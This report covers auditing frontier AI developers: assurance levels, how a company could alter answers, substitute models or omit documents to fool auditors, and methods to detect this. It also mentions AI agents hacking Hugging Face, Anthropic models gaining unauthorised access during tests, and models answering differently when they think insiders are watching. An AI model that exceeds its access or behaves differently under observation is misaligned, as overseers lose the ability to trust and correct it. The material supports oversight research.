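The levels are partly a response to what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. The paper describes four of these errors. The simplest is portfolio blindness, the mistake of judging a company by its best-behaved system.

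In "configuration drift", the audit report describes a different product from the one in use, either because the company changed something around the model after the audit or because the auditor tested different settings. For example, the company might give the model a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users to a different model.

A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm as part of an agent that makes a long series of tool calls. Conversely, strong controls can keep a system fairly safe even if its model has worrying abilities.

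In the last example, a company protects its public product well but leaves the servers that store its model weights exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. They present abstraction errors mainly as honest mistakes that happen when auditors look at whatever is easiest to examine. But a dishonest company could cause them on purpose, without falsifying any documents, by steering the auditor towards its best-behaved system.

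### The four levels

Each level gives the auditor more time and access than the one below, and requires the auditor to take less on trust.

| Level | Duration and access | Main methods | Can find | Would miss | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited assurance) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, its written-out reasoning, a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities, limited attacks on safeguards, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | The company's statements are true |
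| AAL-2 (moderate assurance) | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use and decisions | Repeating some of the company's own tests, checking that the audited model is the deployed one, interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; long-running concealment | The sample is representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
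| AAL-3 (high assurance) | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use, review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
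| AAL-4 (very high assurance) | Continuous; full access plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Checks built into hardware, several independent audit teams, attacks on the verification tools themselves, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception by well-resourced cheats, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | The designers of the checks have foreseen how a company might cheat |

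### What an auditor could sign

The hypothetical developer claims to test every model above a set capability threshold before its staff use it, but its register omits a thirteenth model. An auditor would reach a different conclusion about this claim at each AI Assurance Level.

An AAL-1 auditor would probably examine only the developer's main model, and could sign this: "The documents we received show that the company tested this model before its staff used it. We found nothing to contradict them in three weeks of our own tests." The auditor couldn't confirm that the company had done this for every model. The auditor would miss the thirteenth model, whether it was left out of the register because of a bug, confusion over responsibilities or a plot by managers.

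At AAL-2, the auditor might choose four models, repeat some of their tests, compare the dates with internal decision records and interview staff from several departments. The auditor could then conclude, "For the four models we sampled, the company carried out the tests it reported and followed its policy before giving staff access." In the negligent version, an engineer might well mention the untested model in an interview. The auditor could also find the bug by recomputing scores if the sample included the thirteenth model's score sheet. But if managers had hidden the model, altered the records and briefed the engineers, the auditor would probably sign the favourable conclusion.

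An AAL-3 auditor could go further: "Since our engagement began, we have seen every training run above the agreed size and every release to staff. The company tested each model above the set level before its staff used it." Managers would struggle to hide weeks of computing under another project's name from an auditor who monitored the hardware and could question anyone about the project.

This conclusion still has gaps. A research group that trains an existing model a little further may use too little computing power to reach the agreed size, so the auditor would have to notice the change in the model's behaviour. The auditor would also have to rely on old logs for anything that happened before monitoring began, and the company could have altered them.

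At AAL-4, the auditor could sign a statement that accounts for the possibility that managers are dishonest: "No model above the set level ran for staff on the company's hardware before testing, even if managers tried to hide one." The evidence would include signed reports from the chips about what they were running and findings from a second audit team that shared no tools with the first. The statement would cover only hardware the auditors know about. To find other hardware, they would rely on surprise inspections and rewards for employees who report it.

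Even this would have little value if the company's tests were weak, since the company claims only that it tests its models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a trivial claim has limited value, so they want auditors to judge a company's practices against outside standards as well as check its statements.

### Costs and recommendations

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. An AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit could cost several million dollars a year. Automation might reduce these costs, but auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

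The higher estimates may be too low. In 2026 METR investigated how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and METR used AI to read them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage alone, as much as a whole AAL-1 audit might cost. METR investigated one incident, whereas an AAL-3 auditor would have to monitor a whole company for years.

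Even so, a few million dollars is far less than Meta expected to spend on verifying advertisers. Developers may worry more about losing staff time and showing outsiders their most valuable secrets than about the price.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies, such as those that have recently built a system within three months of the state of the art. They do not say who should move to AAL-3 or AAL-4, or when, but suggest that an agreement between the United States and China might need AAL-4.

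So for now, even the leading developers' auditors would assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Such audits are a reasonable goal if nothing stronger is feasible, but they would not detect the deceptive version of the invented claim.

To increase demand for audits, Brundage and colleagues want governments to require them when buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. They also want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from existing policies, so it is clear who would pay for any harm. They ask companies, philanthropists and governments to fund research on the two highest levels, and they ask the leading developers to take part in early pilots. Some of the research money would pay independent teams to try to fool the verification tools.

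### What has happened since January 2026

The paper judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and counted METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. It expected AAL-2 to be ready in early to mid-2026. It considered AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

METR's pilot with four developers in February and March 2026 doesn't fit neatly into any level. It lasted only a month, like an AAL-1 audit, and METR relied on the companies' word for some important facts. But METR looked at how whole companies used and monitored their agents, while an AAL-1 auditor focuses on one system.

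Companies offered deeper access later in the year. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside the company. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised them access comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

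*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI will give them selected models and training checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), relevant training data, and access to researchers who can explain the material. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and can choose what to investigate within that run.

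These assessments come close to AAL-2 on the questions they cover, and in some ways go beyond it. They also last months rather than weeks. But OpenAI selects the models that Apollo sees, and METR's first assessment covers only one training run, so neither could show that OpenAI had no other risky model.

Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also restricts testimony, one of the few kinds of evidence that could reveal a hidden model. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal.

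Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of the same access employees have. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

AAL-2 therefore seems to have arrived several months late, and only for particular questions. No published audit appears to be labeled AAL-2 or higher. Early 2027 looks too optimistic for AAL-3, because an AAL-3 auditor must be able to examine any system or decision, but OpenAI's assessors work within limits agreed in advance.

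Auditors would also find it hard to apply the labels consistently. Krywko reported in September that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. AVERI staff helped write a first standard for AI evaluations, but Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed and ambitious one.

### Can one scale measure both access and distrust?

Access and distrust increase together on the AAL scale, but they can vary separately in practice, which a single level would not show. When METR independently tested DeepSeek's published models, it had their full weights and did not need to trust the company at all, although the work was nothing like a multiyear AAL-3 engagement. OpenAI's new assessors will see far more of the company, but they depend on it to choose much of their material.

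More access doesn't necessarily make an auditor harder to deceive, either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with no documents. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

Some of the methods that assume the least trust in the company are also cheap. Brundage and colleagues list rewards for whistleblowers under AAL-4, but elsewhere they describe such rewards as a "low-tech" measure. An auditor with an AAL-1 budget could offer a reward, or ask to speak to a randomly chosen engineer that same afternoon. Either step might do more to expose a hidden model than another month of testing the registered models.

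The comparison with financial auditing is also loose. The paper's glossary equates AAL-2 with the "reasonable assurance" of a financial audit. But an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, whereas financial auditors must always consider the possibility of fraud by managers.

There is still good reason to link access and distrust, because a suspicious auditor who can see very little cannot confirm or dismiss the suspicion. Brundage and colleagues call their levels "preliminary sketches" that need more rigorous definitions, and they want every audit report to state its scope and assumptions as well as its level. Auditors could go further and give each conclusion its own level. For the invented developer, a report might give AAL-2 assurance that the company tested the models on its register, but only AAL-1 assurance that the register was complete.

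### Will people mistake a low-level pass for a clean bill of health?

Many people believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which is more than auditors promise. AI audits could easily create the same misunderstanding. In the paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, auditors with three weeks of access "found no evidence" that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A company's marketing department could shorten this to "independently audited for cyber risk". Brundage and colleagues argue that companies that pass rigorous audits should gain an advantage over competitors, so companies will be tempted to do this.

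Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. A company could apparently keep the pledge by hiring someone for an AAL-1 audit, and could then truthfully tell customers that it has an independent safety auditor.

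To address this problem, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to state the assurance level and list what the audit left out. The company could publish a summary, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair. These rules would help insurers and government buyers who read the report, but they would do less for someone who sees only the word "audited" in an advertisement.

Calling AAL-1 work an "audit" is part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues concede that it would not count as one under some standards in other fields. Accountants often call an engagement that gives only limited assurance a "review". Using that word for AAL-1 would have no downside and would make it harder for a company to exaggerate the result.

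### Is AAL-4 attainable?

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-4 "appears infeasible today". An AAL-4 auditor would have to be confident that the company had left out nothing important, which they call "inherently difficult — if not impossible" to establish by analysing a single system. It remains hard even with access to the whole company, because small actions can have large consequences, such as an employee carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

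A company must also be able to prove what its computers are doing without exposing its secrets to auditors, rivals or spies. Cryptography may eventually make this possible, but in the trials the paper describes, it had worked only on small models not used in any company's products.

AAL-4 would also need far more auditors, because it requires several teams that work independently of each other. The paper estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, and that Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff. Unless Apollo has grown a lot since, its team of six at OpenAI is around a third of its staff, and that team is investigating one set of questions at one company.

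The models themselves may also deceive auditors. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. In August, according to Krywko, Transluce reported that frontier models answer more cautiously when they believe they are talking to an AI company's employees. The effects were small on average and do not show that the models were scheming. But newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. Even after confirming that a company is honest, an auditor would still have to check whether its models behave the same way when nobody is testing them.

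Whether AAL-4 is achievable therefore depends on what auditors have to detect. With good hardware records, surprise inspections and well-paid whistleblowers, they could plausibly catch a company secretly training a large model, though the late 2027 date is optimistic even for that. AAL-4 auditors are also meant to detect fairly small hidden training runs, which leave much less evidence.

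## How can an auditor test a model if the company may alter the answers?

Auditors at every assurance level query models, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can change the answers they receive. Computer scientists have calculated how few answers a company needs to change, mostly for fairness audits of models that give yes-or-no decisions.

### How many answers must the company change?

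In the earlier example of a black-box audit, an auditor sent a model 400 applications, half from each of two groups, and the company could hide one excess percentage point by changing two answers. Suppose the company is a lender and the groups are men and women. The demographic parity gap is the difference between their approval rates, and the lender passes if the gap is no larger than a threshold, say ten percentage points.

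The model approves 111 of the 200 men (55.5%) and 89 of the 200 women (44.5%). The gap is 11 points, so the lender should fail. But if the lender changes two women's refusals to approvals in its answers to the auditor, each change raises the women's rate by half a point. The gap falls to ten points and the lender passes, while its real customers still get the old decisions.

If d is the true gap, ε the threshold and n_min the number of people in the smaller group, the lender has to alter at least

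m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up to a whole number. Godinot and colleagues derive this from the fact that no single change can move the gap by more than 1/n_min.

Manipulation is easier when one group is small. If the auditor sends applications from 360 men and 40 women, each change to a woman's answer moves the gap by 2.5 points, so the lender can hide a one-point excess by changing one answer and a five-point excess by changing two. With 200 men and 200 women, hiding a five-point excess would take ten changes. A larger audit increases the number of answers the lender must change, but not the share. With 40,000 applications, half from each group, hiding a one-point excess takes 200 changes, which is still only 0.5% of the answers.

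### Catching changes with canaries

A canary is a test query whose true answer the auditor already knows from another source. For example, the auditor could submit an application through a lender's public website, note the decision, and later slip the same application into the audit. If the two decisions differ, the lender must explain why.

Suppose the audit contains n queries, the company alters m of the answers, and k of the queries are canaries. The chance that at least one canary exposes the manipulation is

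1 − (1 − qm/n)^k,

where q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a canary. It would answer a recognised canary truthfully.

With q at 0.8, each canary has a 0.4% chance of exposing a lender that alters two answers in 400. Five canaries have a 2% chance, and the auditor would need 173 for a 50% chance. Canaries work better when the lender alters more answers. A lender hiding an excess of 20 points would need to alter 40 answers, and five canaries would expose it 34% of the time.

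Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the known answers from the company's public service or from paid crowdworkers. Crowdworkers are a risky source because they can only give the right answer, and an honest company's model is sometimes wrong. One model in the paper's experiments was right 67% of the time, so about a third of the crowdworkers' answers would have wrongly suggested that its owner was cheating.

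Auditors can avoid this problem by querying the public service, as long as the model has not changed in the meantime, but this may be legally risky. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022), which uses French law as its main example, warns that auditors who query a platform as ordinary users have probably broken its terms of service. Unless the law or the platform gives them a right to audit, they could be prosecuted whatever they find. A court might also reject their evidence if they used real people's data, such as CVs found online, without permission.

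### Hiding the audit in a larger set

A company can get away with two changes because it knows which 400 answers count. Meta's clean-up of its ad library in Japan relied on the same kind of knowledge. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that takes it away:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large candidate set, such as 2,000 loan applications.
2. The company runs its model on all 2,000 and commits to the answers by sending the auditor a cryptographic digest. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but the auditor can use it to detect any later change to them.
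3. The auditor draws 400 applications at random, including a few canaries, and retrieves the answers without letting the company see which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

The third step uses a technique called private information retrieval. Say the company holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes down 0, 0, 1, 0 and encrypts each number so the company cannot tell which one is the 1. The company multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, which this kind of encryption allows without decrypting anything. The sum is an encrypted copy of the third answer, which only the auditor can read.

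One retrieval took roughly a millisecond with a database big enough for about a million yes-or-no answers. As in an ordinary audit, the auditor learns only 400 answers, which matters to a company that regards its model as a trade secret.

The commitment probably protects the audit more than the secrecy does. Once the company has committed to all 2,000 answers, it cannot change them undetected, even if it finds out which 400 the auditor drew. Secrecy is still useful because it lets the auditor reuse the same canaries.

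The lender now has to make its answers look fair across the whole candidate set, with some margin in case the draw is unlucky. If N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set and δ is the risk of failing that the lender will accept, Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass by altering

m = (|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers. For a 95% chance of passing, the square root comes to 0.209. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the candidate set, the lender alters (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000 answers, or 220 after rounding up. Five canaries would then expose it 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit.

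### Why the real improvement is smaller

The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass reliably, but the lender may need fewer. A tighter version in the paper's appendix reduces the number from 220 to 198. The formula also assumes the threshold is larger than the margin of 20.9 points, while the lender's threshold is only ten points. The lender could erase its 11-point gap completely with 110 changes.

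Ordinary sampling theory gives a rough idea of the lender's real options:

| Answers altered, out of 2,000 | Remaining gap | Chance of passing | Chance that five canaries expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 points | just over 40% | 0% |
| 10 | 10 points | about 50% | 2% |
| 80 | 3 points | about 95% | 15% |
| 110 | none | about 98% | 20% |

A lender that accepts a 50% chance of failing can alter ten answers with the same 2% risk of being caught as before. It is still much worse off under the protocol, because altering two answers guaranteed a pass in the ordinary audit.

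In the first row, the lender has a good chance of passing without cheating, because 400 answers are too few to distinguish a gap of 11 points from one of ten. For the same reason, an honest lender with a gap of nine points would fail nearly 40% of the time. To enforce the threshold to within a point, an auditor needs a larger sample, whether or not the lender cheats.

### Results on real data

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets: credit card customers who might default, criminal defendants who might reoffend (COMPAS), and Twitter posts that might be hateful (HateDay). They made seven comparisons between groups, such as men and women. For each, they assumed the company wanted to hide half of the gap between the groups, and used the formulas to calculate how many answers it would alter and how likely the auditor was to notice. The candidate set was twice the size of the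 audit.

Hiding the audit roughly doubled the chance of detection. The best result was for race in COMPAS, where the gap was 16.4 points. Detection there rose from 68% to 90% with 50 canaries and from 11% to 21% with five. The worst result was for language in HateDay, where detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8% even with 50 canaries.

HateDay was difficult partly because its gap was only 0.8 points and partly because the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidate set. In the credit card data, the gap between married and other customers was about as small, at 0.9 points, but the groups were nearly equal in size. Detection with 50 canaries was 15%, compared with 8% on HateDay, which gives an idea of how much group size mattered. An auditor can reduce the problem by drawing equal numbers from each group, if the candidate set contains enough people from the smaller one.

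The doubling depends on how cautious the company is. The paper says that in some comparisons the required margin was larger than the threshold, so it counted the changes needed to erase the whole gap instead. By the paper's formula, the margin was larger in all seven comparisons. A company that hid only half its gap, as it had set out to do, would alter the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit and be no more likely to get caught, but it would fail about half the time.

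The protocol also cannot stop a company from treating the whole candidate set differently from its real customers' questions, because both sides know what is in the set. The paper mentions a stronger design in which the company runs its model on encrypted questions that it cannot read, but this is still slow and often requires changes to the model.

### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor can also treat an unusually high error rate as a sign of manipulation, because a company that changes its answers to look fair will usually introduce extra mistakes. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who measures the error rate on examples with known correct answers, such as photographs that people have labelled "smiling" or "not smiling".

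The auditor must keep the examples private. If the company knows the labels and how many errors the auditor will tolerate, it can choose answers that are fair and stay within that limit. This method therefore doesn't protect an auditor who uses a well-known public dataset.

Privacy isn't always enough, because under the paper's assumptions the method cannot detect manipulation if the correct answers show no gap between the groups. In that case, a company that makes its answers fairer does not move them further from the auditor's labels, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the changes.

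Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of celebrities and on US census data about employment. To simulate a dishonest company, they adapted four standard methods for making unfair models fairer and applied them only to the answers the auditor would see. The company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, nearly all of its unfairness in most cases.

The researchers then set a limit on errors, based on the best accuracy that models had achieved on each task, and increased the audit from 100 examples to 5,000. On the task of recognising smiles, the amount of unfairness the company could hide fell to zero. In the other three cases, the company could still hide some unfairness however large the audit was. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit. On harder tasks, even unaltered models make many errors, and a dishonest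 company can hide its changes among them.

This method needs no canaries from the public service, and an auditor could combine it with a hidden audit set. But its theory assumes that the auditor's limit is loose enough never to flag an honest company, and in practice an honest company with a poor model could appear to be cheating.

### Why flexible models are harder to audit

The company may also answer every question truthfully and change its model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that the auditor might repeat the old questions, so the new model must answer them the same way. They ask how much the gap could differ for people those questions didn't cover.

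The answer depends on how flexible the model is. A very simple model might follow one rule, such as approving everyone above a certain income, so each answer reveals something about how it treats other people. A model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers could treat the audited people fairly and everyone else unfairly. For such a model, the possible values of the gap cover a range of

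2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited).

The gap can be anything from −1 to +1, so the largest possible range is 2. After an audit of 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8. The range depends only on the share of each group audited, so no method of choosing whom to audit can do better than random sampling.

In experiments on three datasets, the researchers again audited 10% of the people. On the larger datasets, simple linear models left little room for manipulation. Models built from decision trees came close to the maximum range of 2 on two of the three datasets, but their range was much smaller on COMPAS.

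This worst case shows what an audit cannot rule out, though few companies would have a reason to build a model that treats everyone outside the audit as unfairly as possible. Still, a clean result from a flexible model is little evidence of how fair its replacement will be, even if the new model repeats every audited answer. The researchers hope their results will persuade lawmakers to give regulators more than black-box access.

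### Do users get the audited model?

A company could let the auditor test one model and serve customers another, instead of altering individual answers. Researchers have developed tests for a similar problem, in which a cloud provider charges for a well-known model but secretly runs a cheaper one.

Asking both models the same question and checking whether the answers match doesn't work, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that even with the randomness turned off, providers' answers across 100 questions never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Asking the model for its name is also unreliable, because the provider can instruct it to give a false one.

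In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect several answers to each prompt from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model. They then count how often two answers have the same word or word fragment in the same position. If answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources, the provider is probably running a different model, or running the same model differently.

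In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which means storing a model's weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11 of them. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine providers tested. All of Together AI's services passed.

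A provider can make detection harder by substituting only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a quantized model and the rest from the original, the same kind of test did no better than chance.

Honest providers also run the same model in different ways. They may add their own hidden instructions, called a system prompt, or discourage the model from repeating itself. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a text-based test can wrongly flag an honest provider merely because of its system prompt. It proposes instead checking which software tools the model selects.

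*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate honest variation from cheating. Different settings tend to shift all of a provider's answers a little, while a substitute model produces individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The test first adjusts for the overall shift and then counts the answers that still seem unlikely to come from the advertised model. The auditor compares this count with a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running the model.

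With 200 requests, the test falsely flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The 26 did not include services that ignored requested settings or were known to add their own system prompts. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The researchers also adjusted two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same honest variation. After that adjustment, neither detected any of the 10% substitutions it was tried on.

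The results varied a lot with the substitute. The test almost always detected a model from a different family. But in one set-up, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. When this substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test never detected it, and when it wrote a quarter of them, the test detected it only 7% of the time.

A failed test doesn't prove dishonesty. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined three unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's official service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers say this evidence supports the conclusion that other models were substituted, but doesn't prove it or establish what the operators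 intended. They didn't contact the resellers during the study because a warning might have changed how the services behaved.

An auditor of a frontier developer could use these tests in two ways. If the auditor has the model's weights, it could run them privately and compare the answers with those that ordinary customers get, which would help show whether the developer had handed over the right weights. Without the weights, the auditor could compare answers sent to the official audit account with answers sent to an anonymous customer account. A difference would give the auditor good reason to question the developer, though it would not show which account got the real model.

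### Models that write freely

Some of the fairness results apply directly to language models, because companies also use these models to make yes-or-no decisions. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) audited a language model that classified online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The model flagged comments about Muslims as toxic 22.8 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. A company could hide part of that gap by altering answers, as the lender did.

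The same mathematics applies to some tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 20% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. If the model solves 26, the developer can avoid the safeguards by changing six successes to failures. As with the lender, it would help to make the developer commit to its results on a much larger set of tasks before the auditor draws a sample. However, running a model on 2,000 long hacking tasks costs far more than processing 2,000 loan applications.

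The results are harder to apply when the auditor reads what a model writes instead of counting passes and failures. Godinot and colleagues say their method extends to other measures if there is a limit to how much a single answer can change the result. No such limit exists if one set of working instructions for a weapon is enough to fail the model. The developer then has to hide only that answer, and a random sample will probably miss it.

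Canaries are also weaker for chatbots. A lender's model should give the same decision each time it receives the same application, but a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary even when the company hasn't altered them. The auditor therefore has to compare many answers statistically, as the identity tests do, and those tests are poor at detecting a few altered answers.

If only the developer's staff use a model, the auditor has no public service to compare it with. Canaries and comparison answers would have to come from the developer's own systems, for example from an employee's ordinary account that the auditor picks without warning.

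## What must an auditor be able to see, and how can omissions be found?

Canaries and identity tests work only on models that the auditor knows about. A company can also mislead an auditor without altering any answers, by handing over only some of its documents. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests on a model and six go badly. It gives the auditor genuine reports of only the other 14. The auditor can rerun those 14 tests, get the same results, and still misjudge the model's safety.

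The evidence of an omission lies outside the file, as it did with the invented developer's thirteenth model. Even many searches that find nothing missing cannot prove that the file is complete, though a single missing report would prove that it is not. The auditor can only look where an omission would probably have left a trace, and tell readers how thorough the search was.

An honest company may not know what it has left out. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering files to share with METR. Those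 transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which an automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the known incidents again is a modest check on the search, since a search that missed them would have been too weak. The original gap was discovered because an outsider needed the files, and nobody had suspected that anything was missing.

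### Ways to find what is missing

Random samples are most useful when the auditor draws them from a list that the company needs to run its business, such as its payroll or its log of which models staff use, rather than from a register made for the audit. Suppose 1% of the entries in a log of internal use involve an unlisted model. A random sample of 100 entries has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If the share is only 0.1%, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance.

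The auditor can improve these odds by sampling mainly from the teams most likely to have used such a model. If the model accounts for 10% of the research group's entries, a random sample of 30 entries from that group has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. But the auditor has to choose the sample, whereas in the pymetrics audit the company chose it. Sampling also misses anything that was never logged, and the auditor may not recognize an entry recorded under a false name. Compute accounting, which compares hardware records with declared work, may catch some of what sampling misses.

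Auditors can also compare private records with public ones, as Giglietto did when he found that Facebook's dataset was missing half its users. A developer's researchers might publish results from a model that isn't on its register, or a job advertisement might mention a project that managers never declared. Other organisations may hold useful records too, such as the server logs of a company that an AI agent broke into. Auditors can catch careless omissions this way, but they will probably miss a model that staff used only in-house and never mentioned in public.

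Records from after the audit period can also help auditors find omissions. Financial auditors look for unrecorded debts by checking whether bills a company paid in January were for goods it received in December. An AI auditor could list the models staff use in the month after the audit period and ask when each first ran.

Interviews work best when the auditor asks people in different teams the same question separately. Security staff know which systems they protect, finance staff know what the company paid for, and researchers know which models they use. If their answers don't match, the auditor has something to follow up. The interviewer also has to understand the work. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise that mirrors the development team's, role for role, and that it can't audit a role it lacks. Interviews are good at revealing confusion over who was responsible for a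 test, but they are less likely to expose a secret that a few managers share or that staff have rehearsed avoiding.

An unannounced visit gives people less time to rehearse. The auditor could ask a randomly chosen engineer to open her menu of available models, then compare it with the register. This would expose an unregistered model still in use, but probably not one that staff stopped using last month.

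On-site access isn't enough if the company has already settled what the auditor may ask. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the limits on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. Auditors held to a fixed list of questions can do little to pursue unexpected findings.

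Whistleblowers can reveal omissions that leave no other trace. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In healthcare, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud.

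A bounty for evidence of an undeclared model might have to be large to tempt an employee whose shares in the company are worth millions. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. It dropped these terms after journalists reported them. Legal protection for whistleblowers varies from place to place, so an auditor should also offer a confidential channel that the company can't monitor. Employees can't report a negligent omission that none of them has noticed, and large rewards attract false tips that take time to investigate.

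### How far inside the model must an auditor see?

After finding a model, the auditor must work out what it can do, and researchers disagree about how much access this takes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system and works regardless of the system's internals. They also say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the company doesn't tamper with the answers and the model behaves the same way for auditors as for everyone else.

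*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, the ability to send a model queries and see its outputs, which was all that most outside auditors of leading models had at the time. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which ones will reveal a problem. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model most strongly towards a bad answer, and can train the model a little further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that normally stays hidden. Training data and internal test results help the auditor trace a problem to its cause.

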